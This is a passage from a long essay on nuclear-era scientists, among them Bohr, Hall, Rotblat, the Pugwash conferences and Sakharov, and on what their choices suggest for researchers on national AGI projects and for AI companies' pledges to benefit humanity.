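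Bohr argued that the leading country should move first because it had valuable information to offer, and because governments can judge each other's sincerity only once they start discussing what each would concede. A country willing to hold back if its rival does the same needs to know whether the rival is also willing, and it can find out by making an offer.

Bohr warned that timing mattered because a late approach would look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce." In June 1945, a panel that included Oppenheimer recommended talking to the allies before any firm decision to use the bomb. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer wrote that this "was carrying casualness rather far."

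The seventh step looks like the weakest. Bohr thought that a government that refused openness would in effect admit that it doubted its cause could withstand outside scrutiny. A dictator who controls the newspapers can tolerate that embarrassment, though Soviet leaders did care somewhat about appearances. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned Moscow in October 1946 that its apparent opposition to all verification made it look weak. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international control and inspection. The embarrassment changed the official Soviet position but did not affect the bomb programme.

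### What Bohr did not ask for

People who remember Bohr as a campaigner for peace tend to forget how much he accepted. He told Roosevelt that an approach to the Soviet Union could go ahead "without impeding the importance of the project for immediate military objectives". He never suggested slowing the work or withholding his own. (Joseph Rotblat, another physicist on the British team, did resign.)

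Bohr also believed in working through governments, and he wrote that "responsible statesmen alone" could judge what was politically possible. He sent the open letter, an exception to his usual practice, only after six years of private approaches. Supporters of the 1950 Stockholm appeal, which called for abolishing nuclear weapons, invited him to join. He objected strongly because he thought any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information. In 1955 he also declined to sign the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

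Bohr acknowledged that openness would require greater changes in "countries where new social structures are being built up in temporary seclusion", by which he plainly meant the Soviet Union. He concluded that other nations should help such countries through the change. His appeal could be read as asking Stalin to give up the secrecy on which his rule depended.

Bohr wrote of the duties of "world citizenship", but his main argument does not depend on cosmopolitanism. He claimed that openness was in the deepest interest of every nation, so an American who cared only about Americans could accept it. The argument is more useful to an AI researcher than a purely moral appeal because she can make it to her own government without asking officials to value foreigners as highly as voters. But if one nation's lead were permanent, or a rival were certain to cheat, that American would have no reason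 to follow Bohr, and the case for openness would rest only on what is owed to people in other countries.

By staying, Bohr may also have eased the consciences of people who would otherwise have pressed harder. Oppenheimer wrote that Bohr "made the enterprise seem hopeful, when many were not free of misgiving." Yet Bohr got nothing from Roosevelt or Churchill. A researcher who stays on a national AGI project to influence it takes the same risk, especially if she is famous.

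### Theodore Hall and the secret he passed on

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, made contact with Soviet intelligence in 1944. *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944* (Los Angeles Times) reports that his former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, carried a description of the implosion principle to a Soviet officer in New York. In 1997 Hall wrote that he had worried about an American monopoly "if there should be a postwar depression", and had meant only to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed. According to Gusterson (2023), Hall was also concerned by reports that Groves had named the Soviet Union as the bomb's real target, and he and Sax eventually passed on detailed design information about the plutonium bomb. Hall described his younger self as "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself", but said he was not ashamed of him (Los Angeles Times obituary,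 1999).

In November 1945, the Soviet secret police sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Bohr 22 questions. When asked how many neutrons a splitting atom releases, Bohr said more than two but declined to give the exact number, which matters for working out how much material a bomb needs. Wellerstein judges that Bohr revealed practically nothing beyond the Smyth Report, the official account the US government had already published. Bohr also spoke to the physicist at length about international control.

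The cosmopolitan objection does not by itself permit anyone to give a national project's secrets to another state. Its own premises count against Hall, because if people may not expose foreigners to grave danger without giving them a say, Hall had no more right to do so than Roosevelt. He consulted nobody in Warsaw or Delhi, and the Soviet government he chose to help was far less accountable to its citizens than the American government was.

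Hall did not know that Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, was independently passing similar information to Moscow. This points to a general problem with acting alone. Suppose 100 scientists share a secret, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding that humanity needs him to reveal it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An insider who finds that none of his equally thoughtful colleagues would act has some evidence that he is wrong.

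Hall's defenders include the journalist David Lindorff. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) summarises his book, which argues that Hall and Fuchs broke the American monopoly on the bomb, gave rise to mutually assured destruction and so may have saved the world. Deterrence may well have prevented a war, but the Federation of American Scientists argued that the Soviet Union would eventually have got the bomb without spies. If so, Hall must take both the credit and the blame, but only for the time by which he hastened the Soviet bomb.

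Hall says he first intended to tell the Soviets only that the project existed, which would have been easier to defend. He would have revealed roughly what Bohr was urging Roosevelt to tell Stalin. This would still have been a serious breach of trust, but it would not have spread a bomb design. A cosmopolitan might accept such a disclosure in an extreme case, where a government was preparing to subdue other nations, every lawful channel had failed, and those warned could do something to stop it. It is much harder to justify copying a dangerous technology for the sake of the people it endangers.

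### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. A panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had headed a large public power agency, did most of the work. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), commonly known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

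The consultants thought that inspection alone could not work, as Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). A nation with its own reactors could always claim to be making electricity. The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess at motives. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no single power would be left holding them all if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants also thought that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in weapons, but this turned out to be technically impossible.

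Wellerstein sees Bohr's clear influence in the report. Bohr was unhappy with the report because it did not make the abolition of secrets central.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, rewrote the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946). Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet Union's response five days later.

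| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs atomic facilities** | The authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants, and private firms mine and refine | Nations keep their own, and two UN committees oversee information and compliance |
| **American bombs** | The US hands them over in phases once the authority exists | The US gives them up in stages as controls take effect | Every nation destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking force |
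| **Violators** | Openness gives other nations warning | Swift punishment that no great power can veto | National law sets the penalties, and the veto remains |

Moscow had several reasons to refuse. Baruch wanted Soviet resources surveyed first, before the Americans had revealed or surrendered anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could have withdrawn halfway through with very little loss. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in the Security Council, which was the most conspicuous dispute at the time. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates criticised Baruch's veto clause among themselves as "unrealistic". Yet the veto probably made no strategic difference, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke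 the treaty by building bombs was war, and no voting rule could prevent or guarantee a war.

The Americans were also worried, because their army was going home fast while Soviet troops remained in Europe. According to OSTI's *International Control*, they would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then defeated the proposals.

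Accounts of the Baruch Plan's failure divide the blame differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) treats the plan as an early casualty of Cold War rivalry. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They think that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. They cite the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, but they also suggest more ordinary motives, such as his wish not to look like a messenger boy for Acheson and Lilienthal. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and continued it throughout the talks. Even a generous American offer, which he never received, would probably have failed.

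The Baruch Plan is a poor test of Bohr's argument because the United States offered it after Hiroshima, when it already had the weapon, and the plan required the weaker side to open up first. Bohr had predicted that such an offer would fail. But the failure doesn't count in his favour either, since anyone whose advice governments ignore can say that nobody tried it properly.

### Whether Stalin would have built the bomb anyway

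Realists, who expect states to pursue power and security whatever scientists advise, reply to Bohr that Stalin already knew about the project and would have built his own bomb regardless.

Both claims are well supported. An oral history published by Voices of the Manhattan Project traces the leak to John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked as secretary to the British minister overseeing early atomic research. Soviet agents in New York also sent Moscow a report in late 1941. On the second claim, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. Even Oppenheimer, who greatly admired Bohr, wrote that nothing he knew about Stalin offered "any shred of hope".

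Stalin's knowledge of the bomb project weakens Bohr's case less than it seems to. Secrecy was protecting very little, and every month that his allies said nothing, Stalin could see that they were hiding something from him. Telling him would have given little away, but it would also have earned less trust than Bohr hoped, because Stalin would have recognised it as old news.

A much stronger objection is that he would have gone ahead anyway. If so, p in the arithmetic above was close to zero, and even a brief lead was worth keeping. But the first Soviet bomb was only part of what Bohr feared. The number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and a government that insists on having the bomb might still accept a limit on how many it builds. Nobody can say whether an approach in 1944 would have made such limits easier to agree on.

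Better evidence for Bohr comes from the 1980s. The American physicist Frank von Hippel describes it in the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025). In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen on Bohr's idea, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov suggested letting American seismologists monitor the main Soviet nuclear test site. The seismologists did so, and von Hippel believes this restarted the stalled negotiations that produced the 1996 test-ban treaty. The Soviet government also let Americans inspect a radar station that breached an earlier treaty, which helped get the station dismantled, and in 1989 it let them measure radiation from a live warhead on a Soviet warship. Von Hippel took part in most of these visits, so he isn't a neutral judge. Still, openness came before agreement, as Bohr had recommended, and it helped. But Gorbachev wanted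 openness, and Bohr had hoped that an offer could persuade a Soviet leader who did not.

### How far the argument carries over to AI

Bohr's first two steps assume that a lead is temporary. An extra nuclear bomb adds little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop being worth having. If AGI quickly improved itself, a lead of a few months might become permanent. In the arithmetic, T would then equal H, and a self-interested leader who valued a year of leading as much as avoiding a year of danger would never make the offer. Outsiders also have most reason to fear a permanent lead, since it would leave their own governments unable to protect them. The cosmopolitan's moral objection is therefore strongest in the case where Bohr's appeal to national interest fails.

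Bohr also relied on bomb materials being hard to hide. In March 1945 he wrote that the special efforts needed to produce them would "greatly facilitate such control". The most capable AI systems need large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for, and several recent proposals for verifying AI agreements build on this. But a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves a shopping site, and a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI is already spread through the economy and costs less to enter than nuclear technology did. An authority that owned every dangerous facility, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted, would have to own a good part of the computer industry. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on lessons for superintelligence,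 suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

Openness is the hardest part of Bohr's proposal to apply to AI. Bohr wanted "universal access to full information about scientific discoveries", which was fairly safe for atomic physics because a reader who understood fission still needed an enormous factory to make a bomb. In AI, the information can be most of the capability. A company that publishes a trained model makes it available to every government and criminal. Ole Wæver, another speaker at the Copenhagen conference, applied Bohr's analysis to AI and concluded that nobody can settle in advance whether openness makes the world safer. The answer for each technology depends on whether the danger grows as more people acquire it or shrinks as more people can see it.

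An AI laboratory could let foreign inspectors see how large its training runs are, what its models can do in tests and what has gone wrong, while guarding the models themselves and the methods that produced them. This would keep the part of Bohr's proposal meant to reduce suspicion. But proving to inspectors that it has reached a new capability would also show rivals that the capability is achievable. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists thought that once Moscow knew a bomb could work, Soviet success was only a matter of time.

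Who should make the offer has also changed. Bohr had to convince two men, who between them controlled the whole project. Private companies now do most AI development, so a president who wanted to open American AI to inspection would need their cooperation or a law. A company's chief executive acting alone could not make promises for its competitors.

Bohr's point about timing applies best to AGI. A government that proposed shared control after it had built AGI would be asking other nations to accept terms it could already impose, and they would have good reason to see the proposal as a threat. A researcher on a national project who wants her government to make a credible offer has to argue for it while the outcome is still uncertain, and she needs some idea of what she will do if her leaders treat her as Churchill treated Bohr.

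## Joseph Rotblat's resignation and the Pugwash conferences

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left the atomic bomb project in December 1944. By his own account, he had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and he resigned when he learned that it had given up trying. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in private to discuss how to avoid a nuclear war.

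Rotblat said little in public about his resignation for forty years. When he explained it in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he cautioned that he was leaving out personal matters and that these were not unimportant.

### Why he joined and why he left

In Poland in early 1939, Rotblat found that uranium atoms release neutrons when they split. He calculated that a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion in less than a microsecond. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he tried to forget the idea because he believed scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction, but he feared that German scientists would have fewer scruples.

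Rotblat was working in Liverpool under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. That August he went home and asked his old teacher Ludwik Wertenstein for advice. According to Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, an abridgement of the essay, Wertenstein said that he would never do such work himself but would not try to influence Rotblat. Germany invaded Poland within days, and Rotblat soon proposed to Chadwick that they start work on a bomb.

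Rotblat wanted the bomb only as a deterrent. He thought Britain would need one to threaten Hitler with if Hitler had one, and he never meant anyone to drop it, even on Germany. He was also not repaying a debt to his country. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he explains that he turned down British citizenship in 1943 because he intended to go back to Poland. The agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill allowed only British subjects on the British team, so General Groves had to make an exception for him.

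In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house in Los Alamos, where Rotblat was staying. In *Rotblat Account*, an American museum's excerpt from his essay, Rotblat recalls Groves saying that "the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets." Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. Bohr also made him worry about an arms race after the war.

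Rotblat saw how much money and industry the bomb required and doubted that Germany could build one in the middle of a war, but he stayed because he could not rule out a shortcut. Late in 1944, Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans had given up. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat was almost unable to leave because security officers had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. It contained dated conversations that he could prove were invented. The intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the official reason was worry about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. As a result, his colleagues could not consider his argument while they were building the bomb.

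### How far to trust the story

Rotblat may not have left entirely by choice. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that Rotblat's superiors were also pushing him out. In December 1944, French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris to see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known communist. Groves objected, and Chadwick could calm the quarrel by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, including Rotblat. Brown adds that for some years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

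The only evidence for Groves's remark at dinner is Rotblat's memory, and his wording varies. In the version that OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat* quotes, subduing the Russians was "the whole purpose" of the project, but in the 1989 interview he remembered Groves calling it one purpose. This matters because many people could have accepted a second purpose alongside beating Hitler. Still, Rotblat probably remembered the substance correctly, since Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy and ran the project on that basis.

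The remark probably did not make Rotblat leave. Groves's biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's post, points out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months, which suggests that the news about Germany mattered more. Rotblat's own explanation is consistent with this.

### When the emergency ends

Rotblat thought that only an emergency could justify building the bomb. The justification, and any duty based on it, therefore ended with the emergency. Let q be the probability that Germany would get a bomb, d the harm that an Allied bomb would then prevent, and r the harm that an Allied bomb would do by starting an arms race. On this view, the work is justified as long as q × d is greater than r.

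If d is twenty times r, the work passes the test only if q is above 5%. A Pole who had just watched his country fall could reasonably have put q much higher. By the end of 1944 q was close to zero, so the work no longer passed the test.

Rotblat later decided that the deterrent value of an Allied bomb had been small too. In a passage that the blogger Bruce Miller reproduces in *leaving manhatten project* (2005), he writes that Hitler's last order from his bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever happened to Germany in return. If so, the bomb would not have deterred Hitler, and Rotblat's original reason for joining was weaker than he had believed.

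A practical difficulty is that people disagree about what the emergency is. For Rotblat it was the threat of a German bomb, while for an American with a brother in the Pacific it was the war itself, which continued until August 1945. By then some officials already saw the Soviet Union as the next danger. One emergency can follow another, as it did for Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. According to Times Higher Education's *Bomb parents wonder what they did wrong*, he approved of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds, and later agreed to work on it because the Russians were going to have one.

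Researchers also depend on their government to tell them when an emergency is over. Norris writes that Groves tried to restrict the news about Germany so that the scientists would keep working, and Rotblat heard it only because Chadwick trusted him. Someone who joined a national AGI project because a rival was close behind would similarly have to rely on classified estimates of the rival's progress, supplied by people who wanted her to stay. She could protect herself a little by deciding beforehand what evidence would make her leave and regularly asking to see such evidence.

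### Why most of his colleagues stayed

Few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, according to the CERN Courier, although Germany was clearly losing and everyone knew that Japan could not build a bomb. When Rotblat later asked colleagues why, they most often said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

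Scientists in Chicago, who had finished most of their work on the bomb, tried to influence the decision about its use. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan without warning. Seven of the scientists replied ten days later in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which proposed first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist born in St Petersburg, wrote most of the text, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

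Like Bohr, the group appealed to American interests, warning that the monopoly would be short and that an arms race would follow without effective control. In the passage the Carnegie Endowment quotes, they asked the government to treat the decision as "long-range national policy rather than military expediency". A panel that included Oppenheimer saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

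Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then wrote a petition to President Truman, which he and 69 others signed on 17 July. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibility. They warned that a nation that set the precedent of using the bomb might open an era of devastation. The petition went through Groves's office and never reached Truman.

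The laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, had polled 150 of its scientists a few days earlier. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Another 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, an option that didn't specify whether the target would be a city, and 26% preferred a demonstration in America with Japanese observers. Most of the scientists polled therefore had reservations about an immediate all-out attack, but they kept working.

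One defence of those who stayed is that scientists have no special right to decide policy. Edward Teller told Szilard that the accident of having built this dreadful thing gave them no claim to a voice in how to use it. That view is respectable in a democracy but works badly for a secret project. American voters didn't know the bomb existed, so they could not instruct their government about it, and the scientists were among the very few citizens who could object.

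### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

After the war Rotblat moved into medical physics, where he could be sure that his work would do good. The hydrogen bomb drew him back into politics. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested one at Bikini Atoll that was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Rotblat used a Japanese scientist's measurements to work out that the bomb produced far more fallout than officials had implied. He published this although the British government tried to stop him.

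In *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, Rotblat (1998) recalls that he kept the philosopher Russell informed, and that Russell decided to write a warning for eminent scientists to sign. Albert Einstein's signature reached Russell just after news of Einstein's death. Russell read the statement to a packed press conference in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven people had signed it, nine of them Nobel laureates.

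In the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) asked readers to set their politics aside and think of themselves as members of a biological species. The signatories said they were speaking "not as members of this or that nation, continent, or creed". But they still expected people to act out of self-interest. They complained that "mankind" feels vague and abstract, and that people hardly grasp that they and their own grandchildren are in danger. A reader who cared nothing for foreigners could accept this argument if he believed that a war with hydrogen bombs would probably kill him too.

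The Russell-Einstein Manifesto states that no steps can any longer give military victory to the side one prefers, so its argument depends on neither side being able to win. Like Bohr's appeal to national interest, a similar appeal about AGI would fail if one country could gain a lasting lead, unless that country would probably lose control of the technology.

The signatories doubted that a ban on hydrogen bombs would last. They expected both sides to start making them again once a war began, because a country that had them would beat one that did not. They supported a ban anyway, since it would reduce the fear of surprise attack, but they thought only giving up war would remove the danger.

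Russell wanted signatories from the left and the right. He invited scientists from the Soviet Union, China and India, but none signed. Leopold Infeld, a Pole, was the only signatory from a communist country.

### How the Pugwash conferences worked

The manifesto called for a conference of scientists. India's prime minister offered to host it in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising made that impossible. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, had offered to pay for a meeting at his house there. Rotblat and his friends had half suspected a hoax, because British children knew Captain Pugwash as a cartoon pirate.

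In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash. Four were from the Soviet Union, according to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020). China, Poland and Japan were also represented. About 70% of the participants were physicists, several of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, and many knew one another's research. Rotblat thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants agreed on a report about radiation, a list of arms control topics, and eleven beliefs about science, including that it develops best without interference from any doctrine.

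Eaton paid for three of the first five conferences. By 1959 he had become friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and that year he began insisting on changes to a public statement. The organisers stopped taking his money because they could hardly claim to be independent while a controversial patron funded them.

At a committee meeting in December 1957 Russell argued for large conferences that would address the whole world, while Szilard wanted small ones aimed at governments. Szilard's side won a close vote. Most later meetings brought 25 to 30 people together around a table, without reporters and without any obligation to agree. A physicist could try out a half-formed idea without committing his government to it, then go home and tell officials how the other side had reacted. (Chinese and Western AI scientists have recently held private meetings of a similar kind.)

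This method required members with friends in government, and Kraft and Sachse note that the organisers deliberately invited such people. Rotblat had walked out of a weapons project, but the conferences he now ran depended for their usefulness on people who advised governments and sometimes still designed weapons. His resignation gave him moral authority, but a meeting of only people who had resigned would have had much less influence on policy.

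### The treaties of 1963 and 1972

Rotblat's memoir connects Pugwash with nine treaties. He calls the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests one of Pugwash's first achievements, though he admits that other organisations helped and that credit is hard to divide. Kraft and Sachse observe that participants and biographers wrote much of the familiar success story. They add that historians still know little about how Pugwash worked internally or in most countries.

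The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Rotblat's best evidence that Pugwash helped bring it about comes from Lord Zuckerman, the British government's scientific adviser during the negotiations, who said nearly thirty years later that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along". His direct involvement makes this useful evidence, but it is a late recollection and concerns Britain rather than the two main powers.

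Pugwash made a more specific contribution in September 1962, when Soviet and American scientists at its London conference proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground explosions. Khrushchev accepted the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the stations were meant for a ban on all tests, and negotiations for that failed because the Soviet Union would allow only two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven. The treaty that the governments signed did not ban underground tests, so it didn't need the stations. Public fear of fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis were probably more important causes of the treaty. Pugwash helped keep the negotiators talking, but there is little evidence that it produced the treaty.

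Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. That treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, because each side's defences give the other a reason to build more missiles. If a country wants N warheads to reach their targets and its enemy can shoot down a fraction s of those launched, it must launch N/(1 − s). If the defence stops half the warheads, the country needs twice as many, and if it stops 80%, five times as many.

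Soviet leaders at first found this hard to accept. At a summit in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Americans that defence was moral and attack immoral. American scientists had been making the opposite case to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and in a smaller study group since 1964. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces how Soviet scientists took up the argument and passed it to their leaders. Kraft and Sachse cite a study by Bernd Kubbig that describes the Pugwash scientists as "icebreakers".

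After years of these conversations, the Soviet government changed its position in the direction the Americans had urged. That fits Evangelista's account, but Moscow also had other reasons to change. Its own defences were expensive and could not stop a large attack, and it had good reason to restrain a richer rival. Some Soviet physicists could also work out the argument for themselves. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, whose secret work kept him away from foreign colleagues, urged Soviet leaders to accept an American offer to limit missile defences. Pugwash probably hastened a change that was already in the Soviet Union's interest.

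### The case against Pugwash

American officials suspected that the conferences spread Soviet propaganda, and the staff of a Senate subcommittee argued this in a long analysis published in 1961. The charge had some basis, because Moscow decided which of its scientists could travel. At the first conference, the interpreter for the leading Soviet delegate, Alexander Topchiev, added party slogans to Topchiev's speech. Rabinowitch, a native Russian speaker, then told the room what Topchiev had actually said. Rotblat had already spent half an hour in a car with the interpreter and concluded that he had been sent to do something other than interpret.

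Rotblat answers that the organisers resisted pressure from both sides. The British Foreign Office offered unwanted advice about whom to invite, and one official complained in a letter that Rotblat ignored it. When the Soviet government invited Pugwash to a disarmament congress in Moscow, Topchiev formally proposed accepting. Rotblat opposed him and won. Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him, because he knew that attending would have destroyed Pugwash's credibility in the West.

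This story supports the critics as well as Rotblat. Topchiev had sensible private views but could not express them in a committee meeting. A Western scientist who disagreed with his government could say so in a newspaper, though he might suffer for it, as the chemist Linus Pauling did when the US government refused him a passport in the early 1950s. If only one side's scientists can criticise their leaders, joint appeals for restraint will put more pressure on that side.

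Pugwash's value as a channel depended on how much officials could learn from what a delegate said. Suppose American officials think there is a 40% chance that Moscow will honour a limit on weapons, and a Soviet delegate assures them that it will. If he would say this whatever Moscow intended, they learn nothing and should stay at 40%. But if he would always say it when Moscow was sincere, and only half the time when it was not, because an honest man might avoid the subject, the probability rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%. In the earlier example of two countries that can inspect each other, restraint was the better choice once the chance that the other would hold back passed one half, so even a partly honest delegate could have given the Americans enough reason to choose it.

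Technical arguments also require much less trust. A Soviet physicist could check for himself whether cheap decoys would defeat an interceptor, no matter who made the claim. This may explain why Pugwash did better on missile defence than on promises about Soviet intentions.

Contrary to the critics' expectations, Evangelista argues that Soviet leaders were hard for outsiders to reach but could change policy quickly once persuaded, because they didn't have to win over a legislature. Such changes were also easy to reverse, and ordinary Soviet citizens had no say in either decision.

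### Andrei Sakharov's two kinds of service

Sakharov, the physicist who wrote to Soviet leaders about missile defence, joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme in 1948 and became one of its chief designers. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he recalls seeing himself as a soldier in a scientific war. He believed the Soviet Union needed the weapon to maintain a balance with the United States, and that this balance would protect everyone.

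Karp and Zamiska's reasons for service applied to him as much as to the engineer in Hangzhou, and he also believed he was serving humanity. So a researcher's sincere sense of national duty or concern for the world doesn't show that the researcher is working for the right government.

His case is awkward for people who say that only democracies should hold the most powerful weapons. If a balance of nuclear forces kept the peace, then Sakharov and his Soviet colleagues deserve some of the credit, even though they were arming a dictatorship. One can avoid this conclusion by crediting American superiority instead, as Karp and Zamiska do, or by arguing that a lasting American monopoly would have been safer.

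Sakharov's testimony favours the democracies on another question. He thought that if the United States had held back from building a hydrogen bomb, Stalin's government would have seen this as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on developing its own. His view supports the realists' reply to Bohr, at least for Stalin's lifetime.

Sakharov soon learned how little control he had over the weapons he helped build. After a successful test in November 1955, he proposed a toast, hoping that such devices would always explode over test sites and never over cities. The marshal in charge answered with a dirty joke implying that scientists should make the weapon strong and leave the aiming to others. In 1961 Sakharov sent Khrushchev a note opposing new tests, and Khrushchev publicly told him to leave politics to the politicians. He kept working, and that October the Soviet Union exploded the largest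 bomb in history, which he had helped design.

Democratic leaders had treated Bohr and Szilard little better, but American scientists could campaign openly after the war. They founded a magazine, lobbied Congress and helped put atomic energy under civilian control. Sakharov had only private notes and telephone calls. He believed that one of these, in 1962, helped revive the idea of a test ban that exempted underground explosions. He may have been right, but this is a participant's claim, like many of those made for Pugwash, and the Americans had proposed such a ban in 1959.

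In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay, *Progress, Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, which circulated in typescript until The New York Times printed it that July. He argued that a divided humanity risked destroying itself through nuclear war, famine and pollution. The two superpowers should therefore cooperate and gradually become more alike, and rich countries should give about a fifth of their national income to poor ones for some fifteen years. He thought none of this would work without intellectual freedom, because a society that silences its critics cannot find its own mistakes. He therefore wanted governments not only to open their laboratories and arsenals to one another, as Bohr had proposed, but also to let their own citizens speak.

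The Soviet authorities dismissed Sakharov from secret work. In 1973 forty members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences denounced him in Pravda, among them Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who had sat on the first Pugwash committee with Rotblat and Russell. In 1980, after Sakharov condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, the government banished him to the closed city of Gorky for almost seven years.

Sakharov served his compatriots by opposing their government, as the engineer in Hangzhou might decide to do. If belonging to a nation creates duties, Sakharov arguably fulfilled them better in 1968 than in 1955.

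Andrei Sakharov changed his mind only after he had helped the Soviet Union get the bomb, and nothing he wrote could take it back. He could speak out for as long as he did partly because he had been so useful, and because the government needed physicists and hesitated to imprison its most famous one. AGI's builders would lose that protection if AGI could do the research itself.

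## The AI companies' pledges to benefit all humanity

Nobody at Los Alamos had promised anything to people in other countries, so Rotblat had only his own conscience to guide him on what he owed them. Many AGI researchers work for companies that have promised in writing to benefit all humanity. The most specific promise is in the Charter that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in 2018, three years after it began as a nonprofit.

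### What OpenAI promised in its Charter

In its Charter, OpenAI says that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put the interests of the people she serves ahead of her own, as a trustee does when managing a family's money. Trust law normally also requires a trustee to treat beneficiaries impartially, which is stricter than what most people expect of a private citizen. A trustee for humanity can't count one compatriot as three foreigners, as the patriot in the earlier example did, even if she favors compatriots when spending her own money.

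OpenAI also promises to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power." A national AGI project concentrates power almost by definition. Its supporters and critics disagree about whether it does so unduly, and OpenAI offers no test. But the clause does not exempt governments, including the American one.

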